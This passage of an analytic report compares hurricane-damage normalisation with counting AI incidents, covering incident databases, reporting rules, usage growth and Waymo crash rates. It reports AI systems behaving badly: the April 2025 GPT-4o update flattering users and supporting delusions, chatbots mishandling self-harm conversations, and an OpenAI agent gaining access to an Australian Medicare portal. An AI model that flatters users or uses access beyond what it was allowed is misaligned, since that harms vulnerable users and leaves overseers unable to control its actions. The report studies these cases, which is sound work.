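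The more useful part of the reply repeats the analysis with the 2018 update's losses. Normalized damage then grows by about 0.6 percent a year, which is not statistically significant. The original paper gives 0.656 percent, with a p-value of 0.23. The drop of 0.4 percentage points is close to the upper estimate for the effect of the join. The calculation runs to 2022 but the 2018 update ends in 2017, so the last five years must come from another source, presumably the newer official figures. The repeat may therefore still contain a small version of the same problem.

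The increase in the costliest storms remains statistically significant for the top 15 to 40 storms, with p-values below 0.04, but not for the top 10. This result shows that the join did not create the cluster of costly storms after 2000. But the test still compares the recent warm phase with a constant rate, so it doesn't remove the effect of the Atlantic cycle.

The two growth rates differ less than one would expect from the dispute over them. The 95 percent range for the repeat is about −0.4 to 1.8 percent a year, which includes both zero and the ICAT series' 1.06 percent. The best estimate may lie between the two rates, because the ICAT series probably counts flood damage more fully for recent storms than for old ones, while the 2018 update may do the opposite.

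### Which disagreements are about data

The table compares the main results, all of which cover storms since 1900. In 2018, Klotzbach and colleagues, including Pielke, tested the ICAT series for a trend.

| Study | Loss data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinkle and colleagues | 2018 update | Trend in normalized losses | Not significant |
| Klotzbach and colleagues | ICAT series | Trend in yearly losses | Not significant |
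| Grinsted and colleagues | ICAT series | Frequency of storms by area of total destruction | Top tenth 3.3 times as frequent per century, significant |
| Willoughby and colleagues | ICAT series, extended to 2022 | Growth in five-year totals | Up 1.06% a year, p = 0.059 |
| Willoughby and colleagues | ICAT series, extended to 2022 | Share of the 20 costliest storms since 2000 | 10, with 3.7 expected, p = 0.002 |
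| *Reply to Pielke (2025)* | 2018 update | Growth in five-year totals | Up about 0.6% a year, not significant |
| *Reply to Pielke (2025)* | 2018 update | Number of the costliest storms since 2000 | Significant increase |
| Muller and colleagues | *Monthly Weather Review*, then federal figures from 1980 | No trend fitted | None |

The dispute is about how to compare storms before and after 1980. Switching from the ICAT series to the 2018 update lowers the growth in five-year totals from 1.06 to about 0.66 percent a year. Researchers would settle the dispute if they could re-estimate the damage from recent storms with the methods of 1926, or from old storms with today's methods, but the old reports rarely contain enough detail for either.

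The choice of statistical test explains at least as much of the disagreement as differences in the data. Klotzbach and colleagues and Grinsted and colleagues started from the same series and reached opposite conclusions, because one group tested yearly losses and the other counted the most damaging storms. Both results can be correct, since yearly losses vary so much that the first test would miss most real changes. The second test is more sensitive, but it records only whether each storm exceeds a given level of damage. Neither dataset shows a significant trend in five-year totals by the usual 5 percent standard.

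A real increase in damage could have causes other than global warming. Grinsted and colleagues attribute the increase they found to warming, but as Willoughby and colleagues note, they did not separate the effect of warming from that of the Atlantic cycle. In 2015, Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Madsen found that expected damage doubles with each degree of warming in the region. This doesn't separate the two effects either, because the region is also warmer in the warm phase of the cycle.

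Willoughby and colleagues attribute their trend "substantially but not entirely" to climate change. They list other possible causes, including fuller accounting, missing early reports, the concentration of wealth on the coast and the recent warm phase, but don't estimate how much each contributed. Their analysis therefore can't support the word "substantially". Pielke cites a federal climate laboratory's statement that it is premature to conclude with high confidence that greenhouse gases have already pushed Atlantic hurricane activity beyond natural variability. That statement is a good reason to doubt a confident attribution, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

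Whether the cycle should be subtracted from the trend depends on what causes the cycle, which is disputed. Willoughby and colleagues cite tree-ring evidence of the cycle going back more than five centuries, which suggests that much of it is natural. But they also cite a 2020 study that found no such cycle arising on its own in climate models. If pollution helped cause the quiet decades before 1995, subtracting the whole cycle also subtracts part of the human influence on hurricane damage.

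## What AI incident records count and miss

Researchers who count harmful events involving AI rarely know how much people used the systems, whereas hurricane researchers know roughly how many houses stood on the coast in any given year. AI use has also grown very quickly. ChatGPT went from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). At its average growth rate since 1900, Florida's population would take about 60 years to grow sixfold, as ChatGPT's user base did in those two years.

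The number of incidents in a record is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = deployment exposure × harm per unit of use × probability of being reported

*Deployment exposure* is the amount of AI use that could lead to harm, measured in users, tasks, miles or agent-hours (hours of work by AI systems that act on their own). Harm per unit of use combines hazard and vulnerability. As with counts of natural disasters, recorded incidents can rise because of exposure, hazard or vulnerability.

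Reports of AI incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME*. Suppose that use grew 2.4 times in a year when reports grew 1.5 times. Reported incidents per use then fell by 37.5 percent, since 1.5 / 2.4 = 0.625. What happened to actual harm per use depends on reporting:

| Probability of being reported | Harm per unit of use |
|---|---|
| Halved | Up 25% |
| Unchanged | Down 37.5% |
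| Doubled | Down 69% |

The probability that an AI incident enters a database can easily double. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident has to pass. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as a cause, make a record and disclose it, and then a database must pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 70 percent of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, 12 percent enter the database. Raising each pass rate to 80 percent more than doubles that share, to 26 percent.

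### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and harm separately for chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They estimated that users sought support about suicide or self-harm in 4 million US conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose by a factor of 1.7, but their share of these conversations fell from 60 to 33 percent.

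A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. If the estimates are right, exposure tripled and harm per conversation fell by 44 percent, so a bad response became 3.6 times as likely to end up in the database (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). Half of the 12 incidents are safety tests or general accounts of the problem, and excluding them lowers the 3.6 to 1.8.

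These estimates could easily be wrong. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. The study applied this percentage to every chatbot in both years, so its exposure estimate changes only with the number of users. The estimated fall in harm per conversation is based entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own models in "challenging" conversations, which probably produce more bad answers than typical ones. With rough allowances for error in all these inputs, the study gives a 59 percent chance that harm per conversation fell while use rose.

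### Three records that rely on the news

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on volunteers who submit mostly news articles. Editors group the articles about one event into a single numbered incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

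An incident can be almost any size. One entry covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a single fake poster announcing an actor's death. Editors may also enter a whole campaign as one incident and events within it as separate incidents.

The incident numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Editors added 108 incidents from November to January, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. The 36 percent increase in the last period partly reflects where they looked. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search older local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, and without those 15 the increase is 22 percent.

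Many of the added incidents are also old. Of the first 122 in the May–July batch, only about a third are dated within those three months, and one is from 2020. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that the politics, nationality and expertise of submitters and reviewers can bias such databases, and recommends regular audits. In its tally of AIID incidents, Tesla and Facebook each deployed the AI systems involved in 6 percent of cases, more than any other company. Both companies have many users and attract close press attention, so the tally can't show whether their systems are unusually harmful.

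The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to incidents, and unrelated news.

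In spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as the 1,460 in AIID. The OECD website has since shown about 19,565. In early October 2026, the entry at the top of the list was dated 2 December 2026, so at least one date is wrong.

Much of the gap between the two databases may come from duplicates. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count a lawsuit or follow-up story as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

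The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is little evidence about safety, because the amount of AI news measures public attention rather than use. If incidents double while AI news triples, the share falls by a third, regardless of how harm per use changed. The OECD used its earlier method only until November 2024, so a trend across that date may also reflect the change of method.

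The third record, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify AIID's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* credits AIID as the source, so the tracker's counts cannot independently confirm AIID's. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the team's check of the model's ratings against those of human experts, which covered only ten incidents.

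About half of recorded incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. These systems may cause a lot of harm, but a fake video of a politician is also easy for a journalist to find and show. A credit-scoring model that unfairly rejects people from certain postcodes could run for years without anyone writing about it.

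### Testing press reports against compulsory ones

Self-driving cars allow a rare check on press-based records. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collisions with AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

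AIID recorded at most 4 incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant correlation. The study then assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once from each record. The two assignments matched in 15 percent of months, against 10 percent expected by chance.

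Differences in scope probably explain part of the mismatch, because the AIID series appears to include crashes outside California and crashes of human-supervised Teslas. Even so, a researcher with only the press reports could not have worked out how California's collisions rose and fell.

Abraham and colleagues also found that recorded incidents per million miles declined, and they attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than growing risk. The decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so risk per mile may have stayed the same or risen.

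### What companies must report

The main legal duties differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must report:

| Rule | Who reports | Events covered | Deadline after learning of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | 106 named manufacturers and operators | Crashes with automation engaged at the time or within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles |
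| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

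The US order has applied since 2021, the EU duty for general-purpose models since August 2025, and SB 53 since January 2026. The EU duty for high-risk systems starts when the Act's rules for those systems take effect.

So far, only the US order gives the public a large set of reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, expects about 9,100 crash reports a year, or nearly 2,300 every three months. AIID's batch for May to July has less than 1 percent as many, with 18 incidents in the category that includes cars, robots and unmanned vessels. But the comparison exaggerates how much harm the press misses, because many crashes are minor and a report doesn't mean that the automation caused the crash.

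Compulsory reports have gaps too. Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer, which may never learn that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes than its competitors. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* says that the latest version of the order, in force since June 2025, does little about underreporting. That version also no longer requires reports of some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so the new threshold alone could explain a fall in reports after that date.

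The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency decided to keep the order in its current form, asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. This reasoning makes sense for finding defects, since one alarming crash can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. But without mileage, the reports can't show whether automated driving is becoming safer.

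The EU and California rules will add even less to public counts. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies and doesn't require them to publish their reports.

### Incidents that surface months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew of the access in August and reported it to the government in September, so a count of June's incidents made in July would not have included it.

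A strict deadline would have shortened only part of this delay, because the deadlines in the table start when a company learns of an event. A 15-day limit could have brought the report forward from September to August, but not to June. The case shows that even a leading developer can take about two months to learn what its own agent has done, though one case can't show how many incidents are missing from recent counts. Similar access by an agent on a private user's computer might never be discovered.

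Reporting delays also make the rate of harm look too low when use is growing. In the self-driving study, incidents took 170 days on average to appear in a report. If use multiplies by 2.4 each year and every incident surfaces after 170 days, use will have grown by half before an incident is reported. Dividing newly reported incidents by current use then gives a rate that is a third too low.

Researchers can correct recent counts for reporting delays if records include when each event happened, when the company detected it and when it became public. If 60 percent of past incidents surfaced within three months, a researcher can divide the latest quarter's count by 0.6. The AI Incident Database already publishes the gap between each incident and its first report. The correction covers only incidents that eventually surface, and it fails if reporting becomes faster or slower.

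### Data that would separate the three factors

Usage figures are the most urgent need, because without them nobody can calculate even the rate of reported incidents per use. The figures have to match the harm in question. For example, the total number of chatbot users is a poor measure of exposure to bad advice about self-harm, because few conversations are about self-harm. Developers could publish monthly numbers of tasks or agent-hours for each product and type of use.

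Audits of random samples could then measure harm per use. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 causes harm. Independent reviewers who examine a million tasks would find about 100 harmful ones, with a margin of error of about 20 percent. If they found about 63 in a second sample a year later, the fall would be statistically significant. With samples of only 100,000 tasks, they would find about 10 and then 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers could examine fewer tasks if they sampled risky types of use more heavily and corrected for this in their calculations.

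Dividing the number of recorded harms by the estimated total gives the probability that a harm is reported. If audits find one harm per 10,000 tasks, a billion tasks would cause 100,000 harms, and a database that records 500 of them captures 0.5 percent. Repeating the audits would show whether a rising count came from more use, more harm per use or better reporting.

Audits of a company's logs miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as a fraud victim's loss. To estimate how many of these cases there are, researchers can compare two separate lists. For example, if banks record 40 cases of fraud with cloned voices, the press reports 60, and 20 are on both lists, then the press covered half of the banks' cases. If it also covered half of all cases, there were about 120. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. AIID and the OECD monitor both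 rely on the news, so their overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

Deliberate misuse remains the hardest kind of incident to count, because attackers don't disclose their activity and their failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

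## Scaling past AI incidents to present deployment

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model agreed with users too readily. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring and now has roughly twice as many. If harm scales with the number of users, as normalization assumes, the same mistake would do about twice as much harm today.

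The claim that past AI incidents understate present stakes rests on four premises: harm grows with use, use has grown, the same kind of failure could happen again, and safeguards have not improved enough to offset the growth. Use has clearly grown, but the amount depends heavily on the measure. Driverless cars provide some evidence that harm grows with use. For chatbots, there is little public evidence on whether past failures could recur or how much safeguards have improved.

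### The GPT-4o update

Users reported that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

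OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

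OpenAI's account doesn't say how many people the update harmed. Without a base loss, normalization can give only a multiplier.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, such an update might reach 750,000 such people among 500 million weekly users and 1.5 million among a billion. If the update had harmed one in 1,000 of them, it would have harmed 750 people in 2025 and would harm 1,500 today. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, the share of users in crisis may have been different in April, and the update was live for less than a week.

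### How many people use ChatGPT?

OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million at the end of March 2025. In late July 2026, The Information reported that the number was close to 1 billion. It had therefore roughly doubled in 16 months, while the two Texas counties that Hurricane Alicia struck took 39 years to grow by a factor of 1.87.

OpenAI's stated figure for September 2026 is 1.2 billion users, which would raise the factor to 2.4. But that figure probably includes people who use OpenAI's other products, not just ChatGPT. ChatGPT had taken almost ten months to grow from 800 million weekly users to nearly 1 billion. To reach 1.2 billion by September, it would have had to gain another 200 million in about two months, roughly five times as fast.

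The starting figure is also uncertain. Nolan (2025) reports that in mid-April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that one in ten people used its systems and that the number of users had doubled within weeks. One in ten people is about 800 million, which would reduce the growth since then to a factor of 1.25. But Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that OpenAI still used the 500 million figure when it withdrew the update. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 700 million weekly users for August and 800 million for October, so Altman was probably including people who use ChatGPT less than once a week.

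If ChatGPT's weekly users grew steadily from March to August, there were about 550 million when the update went out, which gives a factor of 1.8. A factor of 2 is therefore a reasonable estimate for scaling by weekly users, and 2.4 is probably too high.

### Users, tokens, revenue and agent-hours

Different measures of deployment exposure can give very different scaling factors for the same company. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) recorded the figures Altman gave for 2023 and October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) published newer ones in March. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The token figures below cover only OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products.

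| Measure | 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 | Growth since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 100 million | 800 million | 900 million | 9 times |
| API tokens per minute | 200 million | 6 billion | 15 billion | 75 times |

Scaled to March 2026 exposure, an incident from 2023 would be 9 times as large by one measure and 75 times as large by the other. For the 1926 Miami hurricane, using population instead of housing changes the normalized loss by only 16 percent.

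The number of users is the better measure for the GPT-4o update, because it affected ChatGPT and not the companies that use the API. API tokens are more relevant to a fault in a model that thousands of other products rely on. But token counts can overstate the growth in exposure, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the same task can take many more tokens than it did in 2023. If the average task now takes ten times as many, the number of tasks has grown by a factor of 7.5, slightly less than the number of users has.

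Figures with similar names can measure different things. Altman said that OpenAI had 2 million weekly developers in 2023 and that 4 million developers "have built with OpenAI" by 2025. The later figure seems to include everyone who has ever used the tools, so the number of weekly developers may not have doubled.

Revenue is a poor measure of exposure for most harms to the public. Malay Mail (2026) reports that OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month in March 2026 and had some 50 million subscribers, fewer than 6 percent of its weekly users. The GPT-4o update also reached people who paid nothing. Revenue depends on prices too, so if OpenAI doubled its prices and kept every customer, revenue would double with no change in exposure. An insurer that covers business customers against losses from AI might still find revenue useful, since it gives more weight to the heaviest commercial users.

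For systems that act on their own, agent-hours would be the best measure of exposure, but none of these figures measures them. Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are a rough substitute. Their number had grown fivefold to 2 million by March 2026. This could understate the growth in exposure, because one person can run several agents at once. If agent-hours per user had also doubled, total agent-hours would have grown tenfold.

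A count of users also does not reflect changes in what they do. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. If the average user now asks for such advice twice as often as in April 2025, exposure to a sycophantic model has grown fourfold, although the number of users has only doubled.

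### More incidents or larger ones

Growth in use can raise the number of incidents or the size of each one, for example if a chatbot's weekly users double from 500 million to 1 billion.

If failures are independent, each conversation has its own small chance of going wrong. If one user in 5 million comes to harm each week, the chatbot harms 100 people a week at first and 200 after its use doubles. The weekly number is fairly predictable. After the doubling, about 95 percent of weeks will have between 172 and 228 cases.

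A shared failure affects many users at once because they all depend on the same model. Suppose the company releases a faulty update once every two years on average, and each one harms one user in 50,000 before the company withdraws it. A faulty update harms 10,000 people at first and 20,000 after use doubles, but faulty updates don't become more frequent.

After the doubling, both kinds of failure harm about 200 people a week on average, but the shared failures harm nobody in most weeks and 20,000 people when one occurs. The annual chance of at least one update that harms more than 15,000 people rises from zero to about 39 percent, since 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.39. A company or insurer that prepared only for the weekly average would be badly short of money after a shared failure.

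The distinction also affects counts in incident databases. If use doubled, a database that records each case separately would contain twice as many independent failures. A faulty update would probably still appear as one incident, however many people it harmed, so the count could stay flat even if the harm doubled.

The GPT-4o update was a shared failure whose total harm depended on the number of users, the harm per user per day and the number of days before OpenAI withdrew it. Withdrawing a similar update in half the time would roughly offset a doubling in users. Releasing it to a tenth of users first would reduce the harm even more, provided the problem showed up at that stage.

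How often such failures occur depends on how often companies release updates and how well they test them. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five and the only bad one, the failure rate was 20 percent. With so few updates, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.5 to 72 percent, so the record is almost useless for estimating how often to expect another failure.

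Published work that scales past AI incidents to present exposure seems scarce. The study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues comes close, but it estimates exposure and harm year by year and doesn't scale an old incident to today's exposure. Insurers and safety researchers have done more on driverless cars, where they can divide crashes by miles driven.

### Driverless cars as a test

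Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes its mileage and matches it with the crash reports it must file with the US government. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

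Waymo's own figures imply about 156 injury crashes in its first 220.6 million miles, to March 2026, and about 183 by June. The total rose by 17 percent in three months, but the rate fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles, because mileage grew faster than crashes.

An independent study provides a better test of whether harm grows in proportion to use. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports for 2021–2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024. The published rates imply that their mileage grew about 4.4-fold, from 9 million to 40 million miles. Scaling the 2023 crashes by mileage predicts 70 for 2024, so the actual number was a third lower.

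Harm grew with use, but apparently by a smaller proportion. Better software or easier routes could explain the difference, and so could chance, because 16 crashes are too few for a precise forecast. Scaling the old incident count by exposure gave a figure of the right order of magnitude, but about 50 percent too high after only one year.

Waymo's crashes can also increase while total harm falls. Its June rate implies about 2.7 injury crashes a week at 4 million miles a week, the mileage it reported in an earlier update. Human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. If Waymo's mileage doubled and every extra mile replaced one driven by a human, Waymo would have more crashes but there would be fewer on the roads overall. Hurricane normalization has no equivalent, because a new house on the coast doesn't replace a more dangerous one.

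### Objections to the comparison with human drivers

Waymo has an interest in looking safe, and the comparison depends on how researchers count crashes for human drivers, who often don't report them. The two sets of figures treat this problem differently:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
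| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes. For human drivers, it raises the police figures to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use the police figures unadjusted and instead exclude Waymo's minor crashes.

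The close agreement is reassuring but partly a coincidence, since the rates themselves differ by more than a factor of two. A comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo would use the injury crash rate from its own count, 0.67, and the unadjusted police figure for human drivers, 1.49. Waymo's rate would still be 55 percent lower, although the periods and the mix of cities don't match exactly.

Teoh and colleagues counted all crashes that a person would normally report and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on just two crashes.

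Automatic emergency braking seems unlikely to explain most of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers, though some critics say it does because human drivers often have older cars, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. According to Waymo, such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. Waymo's largest advantage is at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. A study of insurance claims by Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018–2021.

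Empty cars are a more serious complication. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles whose crashes Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could be hurt and the injury rate was lower than it would be for occupied cars. But this can't account for the whole difference, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent, and Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

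The cars also drive in easier conditions than many people do. Both studies exclude freeways, and Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped (Quartz, 2026). In the study by Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of the cars' crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can correct for this properly.

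Waymo's record is also too short to establish a difference in deaths. At the study's rate for human drivers, cars would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's true rate were half that, the expected number would be three, and human drivers would have three or fewer by chance about 15 percent of the time.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall figures can serve as public relations and distract from traffic jams, minor incidents and unusual situations. His criticism of what the averages leave out is fair, but it doesn't make the injury figures wrong.

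The results may not apply to other companies, since only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for the calculation. David Harkey, president of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". He also considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

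The crash rate is a poor measure of the risk of shared failures because it combines many versions of Waymo's software. A bad release could raise the risk across a fleet of about 4,000 cars before the long-run average moved noticeably. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release that tripled the rate for a week would add about five crashes to a total of 183.

### Replaced models and new permissions

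Hurricane researchers can treat the hazard as fixed because the same wind and water could return. Unless OpenAI releases the faulty version of GPT-4o again, any similar failure would happen in a different model with different safeguards. A calculation for the present therefore needs a factor like *R*, the correction for stronger buildings, but one that covers changes in both hazard and vulnerability.

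OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and to let some users try updates early. These measures should make the same mistake less likely, but they may do less against a flaw that the tests don't cover, even a known one. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but its release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI also warned that its tests would not catch everything.

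The table shows how much the result depends on these changes. It starts from the twofold growth in users, and the other numbers are illustrations:

| Assumption | Calculation | Expected harm compared with April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of users has changed | 2 | 2 times |
| Each user also asks for personal advice twice as often | 2 × 2 | 4 times |
| OpenAI also withdraws a bad update in half the time | 2 × 2 × 0.5 | 2 times |
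| Tests also stop nine in ten bad updates before release | 2 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.2 times |

Under the last assumption, bad updates are rarer but no less harmful. One that got past the tests would still do twice as much harm as the 2025 update.

User growth is the best-measured number in the table, but it matters less than the effect of testing, which has no public estimate. So expected harm can rise or fall by a large amount depending on whether one assumes that safeguards haven't changed or trusts OpenAI's promises. Rough estimates by Mengesha and colleagues for conversations about self-harm suggest that safeguards can improve quickly, though in that case not by enough to offset the growth in use.

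Giving AI systems more abilities and permissions can increase the harm from each failure. A sycophantic chatbot may encourage someone to put their savings into a hopeless business, while an equally sycophantic agent with access to the person's bank account could transfer the money. Scaling past incidents only by the number of users would miss this difference in harm.

Some present risks have no past incident to scale. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, which a chatbot without access to other computer systems could not have done. For that kind of failure, the base loss from 2023 is zero, and multiplying it by 9 or 75 still gives zero. Hurricane records have the same gap where a storm once crossed an empty coast that now has a city on it.

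Scaling is easiest to justify over a few months, while a model and its permissions stay much the same. But the correction may be too small to matter in that time. The number of weekly ChatGPT users, for example, grew by only about an eighth between October 2025 and March 2026.
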